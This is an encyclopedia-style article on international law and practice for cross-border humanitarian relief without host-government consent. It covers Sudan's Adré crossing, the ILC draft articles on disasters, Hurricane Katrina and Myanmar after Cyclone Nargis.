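# Cross-border humanitarian aid without the consent of the host government

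## State consent and how relief crosses borders

Cross-border humanitarian relief is food, medicine, shelter or other help that enters a country directly from a neighbouring one, usually to reach an area that the receiving country's government does not control. That government may have agreed to the relief, refused it, delayed it or never received a request. International law requires its consent by default, and most of the debate concerns cases where it has not consented. Lawyers call the authority that must consent the "affected state"; "host government" is a plainer term.

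On 21 February 2024, ten months into a civil war, Sudan's army-led government suspended relief operations through Adré, the main crossing from Chad into the Darfur region, according to a notice on ReliefWeb, the information service of the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). The army cited weapons smuggling, but it did not control the crossing. Fighters from the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group it was fighting, were stationed 90 metres inside Sudan, while the government was based in Port Sudan, 1,600 kilometres to the east. By July, refugees, traders and donkey carts carrying barrels of fuel were crossing freely, The Irish Times reported in *As starvation spreads in Sudan, military blocks aid trucks at border* (2024). UN food trucks were not allowed through, although experts estimated that 440,000 people in Darfur were on the brink of starvation.

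The UN obeyed the order, saying it had to because the government in Port Sudan was Sudan's sovereign authority. It sent its trucks 300 kilometres north to Tine, where a militia allied with the army let them in. About 320 trucks of food entered that way in five months, but UN officials said Darfur needed thousands. Some aid workers and American officials privately thought the UN was too meek and asked why it had not lined up trucks at Adré to shame the army into opening the crossing.

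In August 2024 the government allowed aid through the Adre crossing for three months, and it has renewed the permission since. The latest extension runs from 1 October to 31 December 2026, according to the Sudanese state news agency SUNA's *Sudan Extends Opening of Adre Border Crossing for Humanitarian Aid*. More than 1,300 trucks crossed in the first eight months of 2026, according to OCHA's *Sudan*, released on 2 October. That is roughly 160 a month, compared with about 65 a month carrying food through Tine during the ban. Permission mattered a great deal, but it was never the only obstacle. A week after the reopening, about 15 of the 131 trucks at the border had crossed, according to Arab News's *Aid trucks trickle into Darfur as army pauses delivery ban* (2024). It was the rainy season, and several roads and bridges were unusable. RSF fighters had looted convoys, and donors had pledged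 half the money the relief effort asked for.

### Why consent is the default

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory, including the right to decide who may enter and work there. Non-intervention is the duty of other states not to coerce it on matters it is free to decide for itself. Sending food does not coerce a state, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, has ruled that humanitarian assistance is not intervention if those who give it keep to humanitarian principles. But a state that sends aid without permission still violates the other state's territorial integrity, as Hugo Slim and Emanuela-Chiara Gillard explain in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Ethical and legal perspectives on cross-border humanitarian operations*.

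The text that aid officials cite most often is UN General Assembly resolution 46/182, *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations*, adopted without a vote in December 1991. Its third guiding principle requires full respect for the sovereignty, territorial integrity and national unity of states. Under the same principle, relief "should be provided with the consent of the affected country" and, "in principle", in response to that country's appeal.

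An appeal is a request that a government makes on its own initiative, while consent is its agreement to somebody else's offer. The words "in principle" qualify only the appeal requirement, so a government that never asked for help can still accept it. Sovereignty "must" be respected, while relief "should" have consent, and the consent is that of the "country", whereas the next principle uses "State". These word choices are weak grounds for a firm conclusion, but the text does not expressly forbid relief without a government's permission, and an Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation, not a treaty.

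The resolution also sets no limit on a government's freedom to refuse. Gillard (2013), in *The law regulating cross-border relief operations*, argues that the resolution should be read together with later texts, and with the treaty articles on relief in war, under which a government may not withhold consent arbitrarily. The resolution gives each state the first responsibility for disaster victims on its territory and urges nearby countries to ease the transit of relief. It also creates a senior UN post, the emergency relief coordinator, who is to seek "the consent of all parties concerned", a phrase that covers more than the government.

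Sovereignty gives a state the power to refuse relief, but also a duty to meet the needs of the people on its territory. The *Oxford Guidance on the Law Relating to Humanitarian Relief Operations*, a restatement of the rules by the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict that OCHA commissioned and published in 2016, describes this duty as an essential part of sovereignty. When a state fails in that duty, outsiders begin by offering relief.

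Agencies also have practical reasons to ask for consent. An agency that works in rebel areas without authorisation can lose access to people on the government's side, and Gillard adds that what agencies do in one country affects how governments elsewhere see them. The UN's trucks at Tine also needed permits from Port Sudan, so if the UN had defied the order at Adré, it might well have lost the use of Tine.

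Requiring consent gives a say over relief to a party that may gain from hunger. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation most attached to working by consent, acknowledges that one cause of refusal is military strategy that aims to deprive the enemy, or civilians, of essential supplies (ICRC, 2014).

### The actors and the law that binds them

A host government has authority over relief because it is the state's government, whether or not it controls the territory. At the Adré crossing from Chad into Sudan, agencies chose not to ignore the orders of an internationally recognised government, as TRT World reported in *Sudan extends opening of Adre border crossing with Chad for aid delivery*, even though that government could not have stopped a truck there. Recognition can be unclear. In *Sudan* (2024), a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS),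 two senior EU officials called the same government the "de facto authorities".

The neighbouring state can also block relief that starts from or passes through its territory. Chad could have closed the Adré crossing as effectively as Sudan did. If a neighbour lets an unauthorised convoy through, the host government may accuse it of allowing its territory to be used for unlawful activity.

International humanitarian law (the law that binds the parties to an armed conflict) applies directly to armed groups, even though they have no sovereignty. The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict takes the view that a group controlling territory is responsible for meeting the needs of civilians there if the state does not. Whether the group's consent to outside relief counts in law is contested, but in practice food convoys need the agreement of the fighters along their route.

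UN agencies such as the World Food Programme are international organisations, and they must respect sovereignty and territorial integrity just as states must. They must also follow their own founding documents and internal rules. These obligations largely explain why the UN stopped at an unguarded border in a riverbed.

The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, but states have given it tasks in the Geneva Conventions, the principal treaties on the conduct of war. It seeks the consent of every state concerned, including neighbouring states, and prefers confidential talks to public pressure. Its staff visit prisoners and deliver food, and they would find it very hard to do either if a party to the war thought they had taken sides.

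Unlike the UN, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are not subjects of international law, so an NGO that crosses a border without the host state's consent does not legally violate that state's sovereignty. It is still subject to the state's domestic law. The authorities can confiscate its goods, deport its staff or prosecute them for illegal entry or for supporting the enemy. An unauthorised operation also loses the safeguards that the law of war gives to relief.

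### Humanitarian principles

A government that lets food into enemy-held territory wants some assurance that the food will not feed the enemy's army. Aid agencies usually give that assurance by committing to humanitarian principles. Humanity means that aid is meant to relieve suffering. Impartiality means that need alone decides who gets help, with the worst off first, which allows extra rations for small children or pregnant women. Neutrality means taking no side in the conflict, and independence means that the agency makes its own decisions, whatever its donors or the local commander want. The UN General Assembly listed humanity, neutrality and impartiality in Resolution 46/182 and added independence later.

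The relief rules in the law of war cover operations that are exclusively humanitarian and impartial, which is less than all four humanitarian principles require. In the Humanitarian Practice Network article, Slim and Gillard see nothing unethical in helping one side out of political conviction, but they object to people who do so and present it as neutral relief.

Governments often cite suspicion of aid workers' aims as a reason to refuse consent, and the suspicion is sometimes sincere. The ICRC attributed part of the problem to international missions that combine political, military and humanitarian aims under one plan, which leave a government unsure what the aid workers are there for. In 2024, Sudan's ambassador to the UN made a similar charge, accusing donors of a "meticulous politicisation" of aid. An agency's good record can help when a government believes such a charge, but not when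 it makes the charge because it is convenient.

### Disaster and war

The relief rules of international humanitarian law apply only in armed conflict. After an earthquake or a cyclone in a country at peace, the legal framework consists of state sovereignty, human rights law and a set of draft articles by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. Human rights law requires a state to provide food and water to people who cannot get them by their own means. Under the provisional 2011 text of the draft articles, quoted by Gillard, outside help requires the affected state's consent, but the state may not withhold consent arbitrarily and should answer offers whenever possible.

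The rule for disasters is much like the rule for war, but the law of war also gives impartial organisations an explicit right to offer their services to either side, imposes duties on armed groups, bans starving civilians as a method of fighting, and requires an occupying army to accept relief when it cannot supply the population itself. After a disaster, the government usually still controls its own border, so its refusal physically keeps the trucks out. In a civil war, someone else may control the crossing and be willing to let relief through, which is why most disputes over cross-border relief come from wars.

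### Cross-border and cross-line relief

Agencies can reach people in rebel-held territory by two routes. Cross-border relief comes directly from a neighbouring country, as at Adré. Cross-line relief starts in government-held territory and crosses a front line inside the country, so it must pass both sides' checkpoints. In the early years of the Syrian war, The Global Observatory described a humanitarian community divided between those who wanted more cross-line convoys with Damascus's consent and those who wanted to enter opposition areas from abroad over its objection.

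Cross-border relief can be authorised or unauthorised, though because of that quarrel people often use "cross-border" to mean "without permission". No treaty defines the term. Relief that enters from a neighbouring state needs that state's consent as well as the host government's. Relief through Adré, for example, has been authorised since August 2024. Agencies also work across borders for reasons other than a refusal of consent. They ran programmes in Iraq after 2003, and in Somalia, from neighbouring countries because it was too dangerous to keep offices inside.

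Three facts distinguish relief operations more usefully than the route does: whether the host government consented, whether the UN Security Council authorised the relief, and whether outside forces used or threatened force to get it through.

| | No force | Force used or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Host government consented | Operation Lifeline Sudan, from Kenya, 1990s | – |
| No consent, Security Council authorised | Syria, from 2014 | Somalia, 1992 |
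| No consent, no clear Council authority | Biafra, 1967–70 | Northern Iraq, 1991 |

Two of the placings need explanation. Somalia in 1992 had no functioning government that could have consented or refused. Northern Iraq might belong a row higher, because the Humanitarian Practice Network article presents the operation there as one that the Security Council imposed. However, lawyers dispute whether the relevant resolution gave the allied armies that authority. The empty cell describes a possible case, since a government can invite foreign troops to guard convoys.

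### The order of the decisions

Such a case raises three questions in a rough order, since each depends on the one before. The first is whether people need help that their government is not providing. Sudan's ambassador said that the famine forecasts for his country rested on "old figures". The second is whose consent counts when one party holds the country's UN seat and another controls the aid route. If the right authority has refused, the third is whether its refusal is lawful. Sudan cited arms smuggling to justify its ban, while EU officials in the EEAS statement called the ban a flagrant violation of international humanitarian law.

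An unlawful refusal does not by itself entitle outsiders to bring aid across the border. What they may do, and under what authority, are separate questions. American officials wanted the Security Council to let UN trucks use Adré without the army's permission, as it had once done for Syria, but analysts expected Russia to veto it. The possible routes into Darfur were through Adré, through Tine or by the long cross-line haul from Port Sudan. The hardest question for distant observers is how to tell relief from a pretext. The ambassador said in a New York Times interview, reprinted by The Irish Times, that the countries predicting famine were looking for an excuse "for international intervention".

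## The duty to seek and accept help after a disaster

Even a government that is at peace, with no enemy to starve, may refuse foreign help after an earthquake or a flood because it is proud, distrusts foreign soldiers or thinks it can manage alone. The *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016), 18 articles by the International Law Commission with a commentary on each, are the closest thing to a general code for peacetime disasters. They are a proposal, which states will start negotiating at a treaty conference in January 2027.

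Article 3 defines a disaster as a "calamitous event or series of events" that causes widespread death, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage, thereby seriously disrupting the functioning of society. Droughts and earthquakes can both qualify, and a disaster's cause can be human or natural. Under Article 18, if a disaster strikes a country at war, international humanitarian law governs the response as far as that law covers it.

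### What the government owes, and what outsiders may do

Article 10 gives the host government a duty to protect people on its territory and provide relief. It also gives the government "the primary role" in directing, controlling, coordinating and supervising that relief. The Commission derives both the duty and the role from sovereignty. It chose "role" over "responsibility" partly so that a government short of resources could leave some coordination to others.

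Article 11 adds a duty to look for help abroad "to the extent that a disaster manifestly exceeds its national response capacity". A country with enough soldiers to clear the roads but no field hospitals must therefore seek foreign help only for the hospitals. The duty applies once a disaster looks likely to exceed national capacity, even if it has not yet done so. An earlier version, in the International Law Commission's *Protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2011), lacked the word "manifestly", so the final text sets a higher threshold.

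The government judges its own capacity, although it must do so in good faith, and it chooses whom to approach. The Commission worded the duty as one to "seek" help rather than "request" it, because a request might imply that the government has already consented to whatever arrives, whereas seeking help opens a negotiation.

The Commission bases this duty largely on human rights law. States that have joined the main human rights treaties must take active steps to protect life and make food available, and a natural catastrophe does not suspend the right to life. Asking for help is one such step when a government lacks the means and others have them. The UN committee that monitors the treaty on economic and social rights had already applied this reasoning to food. In its view, a government that says it cannot make food available must prove that it sought international support and failed to get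 it. The committee's reading does not bind states as the treaty does, but it is the best evidence that some duty to ask already exists, regardless of what happens to the draft articles.

Under Article 12, states, the UN and other organisations "may offer" assistance, and an offer does not count as interference in a country's internal affairs. They do not have to make an offer, and the host government does not have to accept any particular one. If the host government sends one of them a specific request, the recipient must consider it and reply "expeditiously".

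### When a refusal is arbitrary

Under Article 13, as in the 2011 text, outside help needs the host government's consent, which "shall not be withheld arbitrarily". The government must also, "whenever possible", announce its decision on an offer in a timely manner.

According to the commentary, a refusal is not arbitrary if the government is able and willing to mount an adequate and effective response from its own resources, if it has accepted appropriate and sufficient help from somebody else, or if the offer breaks the draft articles' rules, for instance because the donor would discriminate among the victims. But if the offer follows those rules and no other help is available, the Commission sees "a strong inference" that the refusal is arbitrary. It also thinks that three tests lawyers developed for refusals in war are useful after disasters.

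The Commission encourages a government that refuses aid to give its reasons, but the draft articles do not oblige it to. The Commission adds that a failure to give reasons may support an inference that the refusal is arbitrary. The rule is mild but has some practical force, since a government that refuses without explanation gives up its best evidence of good faith.

If a government does not answer an offer of aid within a reasonable time, its silence may also count as an arbitrary refusal. It can answer all the offers with one public announcement instead of writing to each donor. The duty to reply applies "whenever possible", but this excuses a government only in extreme cases, such as its own collapse.

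A government can also place conditions on the help it accepts. Article 14 lets it reject assistance that is unnecessary or harmful, and set standards for safety, nutrition or cultural suitability. It must indicate what kind of help it wants and how much. The conditions must take account of the victims' needs, and assessing those needs must not delay the relief.

### Hurricane Katrina and the Haiti earthquake

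Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans at the end of August 2005, and more than a hundred governments and organisations offered the United States help. President George W. Bush said he did not expect much foreign help because he had not asked for any. Within days, his government asked NATO and the European Union for blankets, first-aid kits, water trucks and ration packs. It never accepted Cuba's offer of about 1,500 doctors, and the State Department said that enough American doctors had offered to help.

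The draft articles did not exist yet, but they give a way to judge that decision. The United States had one of the largest medical professions in the world, was accepting plenty of other foreign help, and gave a reason for declining this offer. If the reason was true, the refusal was not arbitrary, even though hostility between the two governments probably made refusing easier. The case against Washington would be stronger if somebody could show that patients went untreated because there were too few doctors, and that Cuba could have supplied more in time.

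Bush's initial confidence is harder to defend. Thousands of people waited for days in the Superdome stadium and the city's convention centre without enough food, water or medical care. The country clearly had the capacity to look after them, but the commentary's test is an "adequate and effective response", and food held in another state does not meet it. A government can justify refusing help by pointing to its own resources only if those resources are reaching people.

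Critics also had a good case over aid that Washington had accepted. Britain sent military ration packs, but the US Department of Agriculture stopped their distribution because of import rules on British beef. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that agencies had accepted foreign meals and medical supplies that could not be used in the United States, and then had to pay to store them. Food safety is a legitimate condition under Article 14, but the condition should have been settled before the food was flown out.

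The earthquake of January 2010 destroyed Haiti's presidential palace and most of its ministries. The government asked for help and let American forces run the airport in Port-au-Prince. It could not have made the American argument that it had enough resources of its own. If it had turned away 1,500 foreign doctors, it would have needed to show that better help was already on the way or that something was wrong with the offer. Wealthy states have no more freedom to refuse aid, but the most common excuse, that a state can manage alone, is more likely to be true of them. Myanmar's military rulers had much less of an excuse when they kept foreign relief workers out after Cyclone Nargis in 2008.

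### Aid that stops without a refusal

The British rations are one of many cases in which a government agrees to accept help and its ordinary rules then keep the help out. A surgeon may need a visa, a work permit and a local medical licence, and a water pump may need a customs declaration and payment of import duty. The officials who enforce these rules may not want to block aid.

The Commission notes that the League of Red Cross Societies was already objecting in 1975 that slow visas delayed the departure of relief teams. Its successor, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), drew up guidelines in 2007 on how countries should regulate foreign disaster relief. They are voluntary and deal mostly with practical matters: quick visas, customs and tax waivers for relief goods, and temporary recognition of foreign doctors' qualifications. The work of putting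 such rules into national law is called international disaster response law. A model act for parliaments to adapt followed in 2013. IFRC (2026) lists 22 governments it has supported on disaster laws and policies, including those of Comoros and Nepal but also Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom.

Article 15 of the draft articles would make much of this a legal duty by requiring governments to take the measures needed for "prompt and effective" assistance, including on visas, work permits, customs, tariffs and transport. The Commission's commentary suggests that a state could reduce or waive border inspections, recognise foreign vehicle registrations and relax its rules on radio equipment. It also covers search dogs, which it classes as equipment. The reasoning is that procedures meant to protect a country's economic interests can obstruct life-saving cargo, and that delayed goods can quickly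 lose their usefulness.

This part of the project may help more people than the argument over refusals, because it applies in every disaster where the government accepts help. The Red Cross movement also stresses it in public. At UN headquarters in September 2026, the IFRC's observer, Dylan Winder, said a treaty could help relief teams deploy faster and simplify customs and border procedures, according to Crónica's *Cruz Roja y astronautas exigen pacto global para personas ante catástrofes naturales* (2026).

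### The objections

Several governments reject a duty to ask for help. China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* would change "has the duty to" in Article 11 to "may" and let the affected state decide whether a disaster exceeds its capacity. China argues that sovereignty implies this discretion and that states do not in practice act as though they must ask. Its submission cites similar points from other states. Malaysia, South Africa and Cuba wanted each state to judge its own capacity. Brazil said that states have a right to seek help but no obligation, and South Korea asked what practical standard would show that a disaster "manifestly" exceeded a state's capacity.

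Grosso (2025), deputy legal adviser of the US mission to the UN, said in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* that it was unclear when the duty would arise, and that the draft could suggest that states have different legal obligations depending on their capacities. The draft could be read that way, since a poor country would reach the limit of its capacity sooner than a rich one. That is not necessarily unfair, because both have the same duty to protect people and only their need to ask for help differs.

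The 2007 guidelines had avoided most of this dispute. Under them, a state "should" seek help if it "determines" that a disaster exceeds its coping capacity, so the state makes that judgement and seeking help is only recommended. Article 11 made seeking help a duty and dropped the reference to the state's own determination, whereas China's "may" is weaker than even the guidelines' "should".

The ban on arbitrary refusal has drawn even more criticism. China would delete it, arguing that the term is vague and invites abuse, that the Commission took the rule from non-binding documents, and that a rule developed for armed conflict may not suit floods. Algeria wanted the word "arbitrarily" removed. Iran called the test subjective and open to political influence. Russia would accept a moral and political duty but not a legal one.

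The commentary does elaborate on how to determine arbitrariness by describing the three situations above, so China overstates its first reason when it says otherwise. However, Article 13 itself does not include these situations or name anyone to decide whether a government's excuse is true. Malaysia and Ireland asked who would decide. The fear of abuse is reasonable, because a powerful state could accuse a weak one of an arbitrary refusal with no court or panel to check the claim.

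The draft limits what an accuser could do with such a claim. Article 13 still requires consent, and Article 3 defines an "assisting State" as one that provides help with the affected state's consent, so outsiders who went in without it would be acting outside the scheme. Grosso wanted exceptions for cases where a government has collapsed and nobody can give consent, or where the Security Council has authorised the relief. The Commission's text excuses a collapsed government from answering offers but has no provision on who may then let the aid in.

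Some governments want a weaker text, but the United Kingdom now proposes to state in Article 13 that failing to answer an offer of help in good time may count as an arbitrary refusal. It had earlier pointed out that arbitrariness is hard to establish. It had no comments on the duty to seek help.

China also objected that the draft articles apply to territory under a state's "jurisdiction or control" as well as to its own territory. If a flood hits occupied or disputed land, two governments could both be the affected state, and an aid agency might need permission from each, a problem that also arises in wars. China would delete the phrase, but an occupying power would then have fewer duties under the treaty to the people it controls.

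### How far the articles are law

The draft articles are not currently binding. The Commission described them as a mixture of codification (writing down existing law) and progressive development (proposing new law). The requirement of consent is existing law, and hardly anyone disputes it in ordinary cases. The government's duty to protect life under the human rights treaties it has joined is also existing law.

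The ban on arbitrary refusal has weaker support in peacetime. The Commission relied on UN principles for displaced people, General Assembly resolutions and the work of the Institute of International Law, a private body of scholars. These documents are consistent, which gives the rule some support, but China is right that no universal treaty contains the rule for disasters. For now, a government that turns away help after an earthquake most clearly breaks the law when its refusal leads to deaths that it had a treaty duty to prevent. The Commission said only that a refusal might violate the right to life "under certain conditions".

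A treaty would settle part of this for the states that joined it. The Commission recommended one in 2016, and the General Assembly put off its decision until 2020 (*Remarks on the International Law Commission's Draft Articles*, 2017). In 2024 the Assembly decided, in resolution 79/128, to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2027. Governments and groups of governments had sent in 45 submissions by June 2026 (Platform on Disaster Displacement, 2026). Three more, including one from the United States, arrived after a preparatory committee met at the start of September (United Nations, *Proposals for amendments*).

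Under the United Nations' published timetable, the conference will meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027, and for two more weeks in August if the delegates need them. Its working text will present the Commission's articles alongside the governments' proposals, so it will contain both the ban on arbitrary refusal and China's request to delete it.

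## Negotiating entry: Myanmar after Cyclone Nargis

Cyclone Nargis came ashore in Myanmar on 2 May 2008 and reached Yangon, the country's largest city, that night. It pushed a wave about 3.5 metres high across the Irrawaddy delta, a plain of rice fields and canals where boats are the only way into some villages. More than 130,000 people died or went missing, and the storm severely affected about 2.4 million. There was no fighting in the delta, so the law of war did not apply, and the draft articles on disasters were still years away. Outsiders who wanted to help had to bargain with the military junta led by Senior General Than Shwe.

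The junta never refused all foreign help. On 5 May its ministers told diplomats and UN officials that they were open to it. OCHA staff understood this to mean goods handed to the government's own relief agencies, according to the situation reports collected in Burma Library's *Cyclone Nargis*. Over the next three weeks, the dispute was mostly over who could enter the country and who could travel on from Yangon to the delta.

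### From landfall to the agreement of 23 May

Ford (2010), in *Is the Failure to Respond Appropriately to a Natural Disaster a Crime*, used press reports to reconstruct the junta's refusals of aid. The United States offered naval ships and aircraft, and French, British and Indian ships were in position by 8 May. The junta declined them all, although it later let some American planes land with supplies. It turned back an aircraft carrying a search-and-rescue team, and at one point it seized everything the World Food Programme had flown in. On 11 May the programme's spokesperson said only a tenth of the necessary aid was getting through.

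Foreign aid workers had even more trouble getting in than goods did. By 12 May the junta had approved 3 of 29 visa applications from international NGOs and 1 of 25 from UN agencies, according to OCHA figures cited in *The Legal Politics of Jurisdiction* (2014), a study of the regional response. On 18 May the UN had 72 international staff in Yangon. None had permission to work in the delta, although 109 of their Burmese colleagues were already there.

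The first opening came through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the ten-member regional bloc that includes Myanmar. On 19 May its foreign ministers announced that Myanmar would accept medical workers from every ASEAN country. Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, met Than Shwe for two hours on 23 May and announced afterwards that aid workers of any nationality could enter and travel to the people who needed them. The junta issued no account of its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. chief announces accord with Myanmar on cyclone aid*, and the UN did not yet know how the promise would work in practice. On 28 May the government approved all 45 pending UN visa requests.

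| Date in 2008 | Foreign staff | People who had received some aid |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Junta had approved 4 of 54 visa applications | No estimate |
| 17–18 May | No international UN staff had permission to work in the delta | 500,000 (21%) |
| 23–24 May | 198 health workers from six Asian countries were in the affected areas | 1,017,000 (42%) |
| 4–9 June | UN staff had 179 visas, and 86 had visited the affected areas | 1.3 million (54%) |
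| 19–23 June | UN staff had more than 230 visas, and over 200 had visited | 1.3 million (54%) |

These percentages make the operation look more successful than it was. In the 15 worst-hit townships, aid had reached only 23% of people by 24 May. In Bogale, in the far south, OCHA estimated that 4.5% of those who needed plastic sheeting had received any. Most of the people in the June figure had received very basic help that fell below minimum standards, and many villages had received nothing from the UN, the Red Cross or foreign NGOs.

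The figures for 17 and 24 May also differ in coverage, since only the later one includes the Myanmar Red Cross and local groups. Without those groups, the number of people reached by the UN and international NGOs rose from about 500,000 to 793,000 in the week before Ban's agreement could have had much effect. The UN and NGOs relied largely on Burmese employees. MSF (Médecins Sans Frontières, or Doctors Without Borders) had about 26 visas for foreign staff at one stage of the response, but more than 250 people working in the delta. Still, MSF said the lack of international staff had considerably hampered the overall effort, and it most wanted to bring in emergency specialists.

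### What the ASEAN mechanism let in

On 25 May a donor conference in Yangon set up the Tripartite Core Group, through which Myanmar's government, ASEAN and the UN oversaw the relief. Its leading members were Myanmar's deputy foreign minister, the Thai ambassador and the UN's humanitarian coordinator. They dealt with visa extensions, travel permits and helicopters. The group also ran a survey in which some 250 people, including government officials and aid workers, visited 30 townships in ten days. At the time of the conference, 10 to 15 relief flights a day were landing in Myanmar. On 2 June the UN's logistics operation made its first helicopter delivery to Labutta, one of the worst-hit towns, bringing half a tonne of biscuits.

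Access improved unevenly. On 10 June the government issued new rules that sent visa and travel requests through several ministries. Many of these had no instructions for handling the requests, and delays grew. Ten days later the Tripartite Core Group agreed to return to the old procedure, and officials cleared nearly the whole backlog over a weekend. The agencies would probably have waited longer without a standing forum that included a deputy foreign minister.

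ASEAN later counted 3,833 visas. Ten international NGOs had worked in the delta before the storm, and by April 2010, according to *The Legal Politics of Jurisdiction*, 114 organisations had reported activities there. But a visa did not guarantee useful access. Most visas issued to UN staff by mid-June allowed a single two-week visit, and UN News (2008) reported that some workers could stay in the delta for only two or three days. NGOs had more trouble than the UN. Some waited three weeks for visas, and police turned some away at checkpoints despite their permits.

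### Why the generals held out

The junta held a referendum on a new constitution as scheduled on 10 May, a week after the storm, and postponed the vote only in the worst-hit areas. It then announced that 92% of voters had approved. Junk (2015), in *Testing Boundaries*, argues that the referendum added to an atmosphere of fear, in which the generals worried about opposition at home as well as pressure from abroad. Soldiers had crushed protests led by Buddhist monks only eight months earlier, and the generals would not have wanted foreign aid workers travelling through the countryside as witnesses.

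The generals also feared invasion. They had poor relations with the Western governments whose warships were waiting offshore, and France's ambassador to the UN said that his country "could send men". *The Legal Politics of Jurisdiction* cites the scholar Andrew Selth, who thought the fear was genuine. It is a good explanation for why the generals refused the ships, but it explains much less well why police warned Burmese citizens not to hand out food, or why 21 people who had led local relief work ended up in prison. The generals were probably at least as concerned about keeping control at home as they were about the warships.

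The junta may also have had a less political motive. Directors of several relief organisations said the army was stealing, diverting or storing some of the aid. The junta denied that it had failed the victims and threatened to punish anyone who embezzled relief. But it barred foreigners from following donated goods to the delta, so donors could not check where the aid went.

### The responsibility to protect

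On 7 May Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister and a co-founder of MSF, proposed using the responsibility to protect to obtain a UN resolution that would authorise aid deliveries and impose them on the Burmese government. States had committed to the doctrine three years earlier, at the UN's 2005 World Summit, where leaders accepted that each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and a government was "manifestly failing" to protect its people from those crimes.

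The 2005 text therefore does not cover natural disasters or license any government to act without the Council, and both limits mattered in Myanmar. An international commission that coined the phrase in 2001 had included "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes", but governments left them out of the 2005 text. Junk describes this omission as deliberate.

Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired that commission, suggested a way around the first limit. He argued in the Guardian that if the generals continued on their course, there would be "at least a prima facie case" that their intransigence was a crime against humanity. Their treatment of the survivors, rather than the cyclone itself, would then trigger the doctrine. Evans also warned that invoking the doctrine over Myanmar could weaken support for using it against mass killing, so both sides quoted him.

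China replied that a natural disaster did not threaten international peace and so was outside the Security Council's remit. Its envoy asked why the Council had not stepped in when a heatwave killed some 11,000 people in France in 2003. The comparison was poor because nobody had accused France of keeping foreign doctors away from the victims. Indonesia also opposed Council action and, like Thailand, Singapore and Vietnam, favoured a regional response. Britain's UN ambassador agreed with China that the responsibility to protect did not cover natural disasters, although his foreign secretary was more open to applying it.

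Some of the doctrine's own supporters rejected Kouchner's proposal. The Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect argued in *Cyclone Nargis and the Responsibility to Protect* (2008) that there was no evidence the authorities widely intended to cause great suffering, because they were allowing some aid and not stopping agencies already in the area. MSF's legal director in France, Françoise Bouchet-Saulnier, argued in Doctors Without Borders' *Myanmar* that the obstruction was real but did not amount to genocide or mass crime. In her view, no rule allowed NGOs or states to override a government's refusal after a disaster, and only the Security Council could impose a decision. MSF had itself worked in Afghanistan in the 1980s without Kabul's consent, but it had the agreement of the fighters who held the ground, and no such group controlled the delta.

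### Crimes against humanity

Ford took up Evans's suggestion and asked what a court would need to find a crime against humanity. The crime consists of an act from a fixed list, which includes murder, extermination and "other inhumane acts", committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Ford set aside war crimes because there was no armed conflict in the delta, and genocide and ethnic cleansing because there was no evidence that the junta was trying to destroy or drive out an ethnic or religious group. He argued that the Council could act without the proof a criminal conviction requires, since waiting for a trial would defeat a doctrine meant to save lives. He did not claim that crimes against humanity had taken place.

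On the first element, there was a reasonable case against the generals. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, depriving people of food and medicine counts as extermination if the aim is to destroy part of a population. Nothing made public in 2008 showed such an aim. A charge of "other inhumane acts" would have been easier to argue, because a prosecutor could argue that the generals knew great suffering would follow, as UN officials had been warning them almost daily.

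The second element is harder to prove. An "attack" need not involve weapons, but under the Rome Statute it must follow a state or organisational policy, and the court's guidance does not allow judges to infer such a policy solely from a government's failure to act. A prosecutor would have had to rely on the junta's actions, such as seizing food, turning back planes and stopping volunteers at checkpoints. These actions answer part of the Asia-Pacific Centre's objection, since a government can have a policy of obstruction without blocking every shipment. The main issue at trial would have been whether the policy was aimed at the survivors or at foreigners whom the junta distrusted.

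Ford correctly warned that a formal investigation would find the facts more complicated than the press reports. His own claim that the junta barred all foreigners from the delta for the first three weeks was wrong. A 47-member Indian medical team was treating nearly 1,500 people a day there from 17 May, and OCHA listed Thai, Chinese and Bangladeshi teams by 22 May. This supports the generals' defence, because they were admitting help from governments they trusted, but it also weakens it, because they evidently could admit foreign doctors when they wanted to. The evidence justified an investigation but did not come close to proving the crime.

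A finding against Myanmar's military government would not have opened the border. The United States and some European governments considered a UN Security Council resolution to authorise aid without the government's consent, but apparently dropped the idea when it became clear that China would veto it. France settled for requesting a briefing and a Council statement calling for access, and received only the briefing.

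### Whether the threat helped

Thomas Matussek, then Germany's ambassador to the UN, later told Junk that the French escalation had "delayed the delivery of humanitarian aid by several weeks". The scholar Jürgen Haacke thought instead that talk of the responsibility to protect had put pressure on the junta and was crucial in pushing ASEAN to mediate. *The Burma Cyclone and the Responsibility to Protect* (Cohen, 2008) reported that some supporters saw Kouchner as the "bad cop" who made the UN and ASEAN look like good cops. Participants at a June 2008 panel, summarised by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, were divided along the same lines.

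The dates count against Matussek's version. UN assessors were already waiting for visas when Kouchner spoke on 7 May, so he could have prolonged the refusal but not caused it. Ban reached his agreement 16 days later. The French proposal could have delayed access by "several weeks" only if it was responsible for practically all of those 16 days.

But the case that the threat helped is not strong. The junta gave way while the warships were offshore, but other events in the same days could also explain why. On 16 May the official count of dead and missing nearly doubled, to about 134,000, which made it harder to claim that everything was under control. Donors were also due to meet in Yangon on 25 May, and the government wanted their money. USAID reported that the government let in the leader of an American disaster team on 21 May for an assessment before that meeting. The threat may also have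 both helped and hurt, by giving ASEAN's ministers an argument to use on the generals while confirming the generals' suspicion of Western aid workers.

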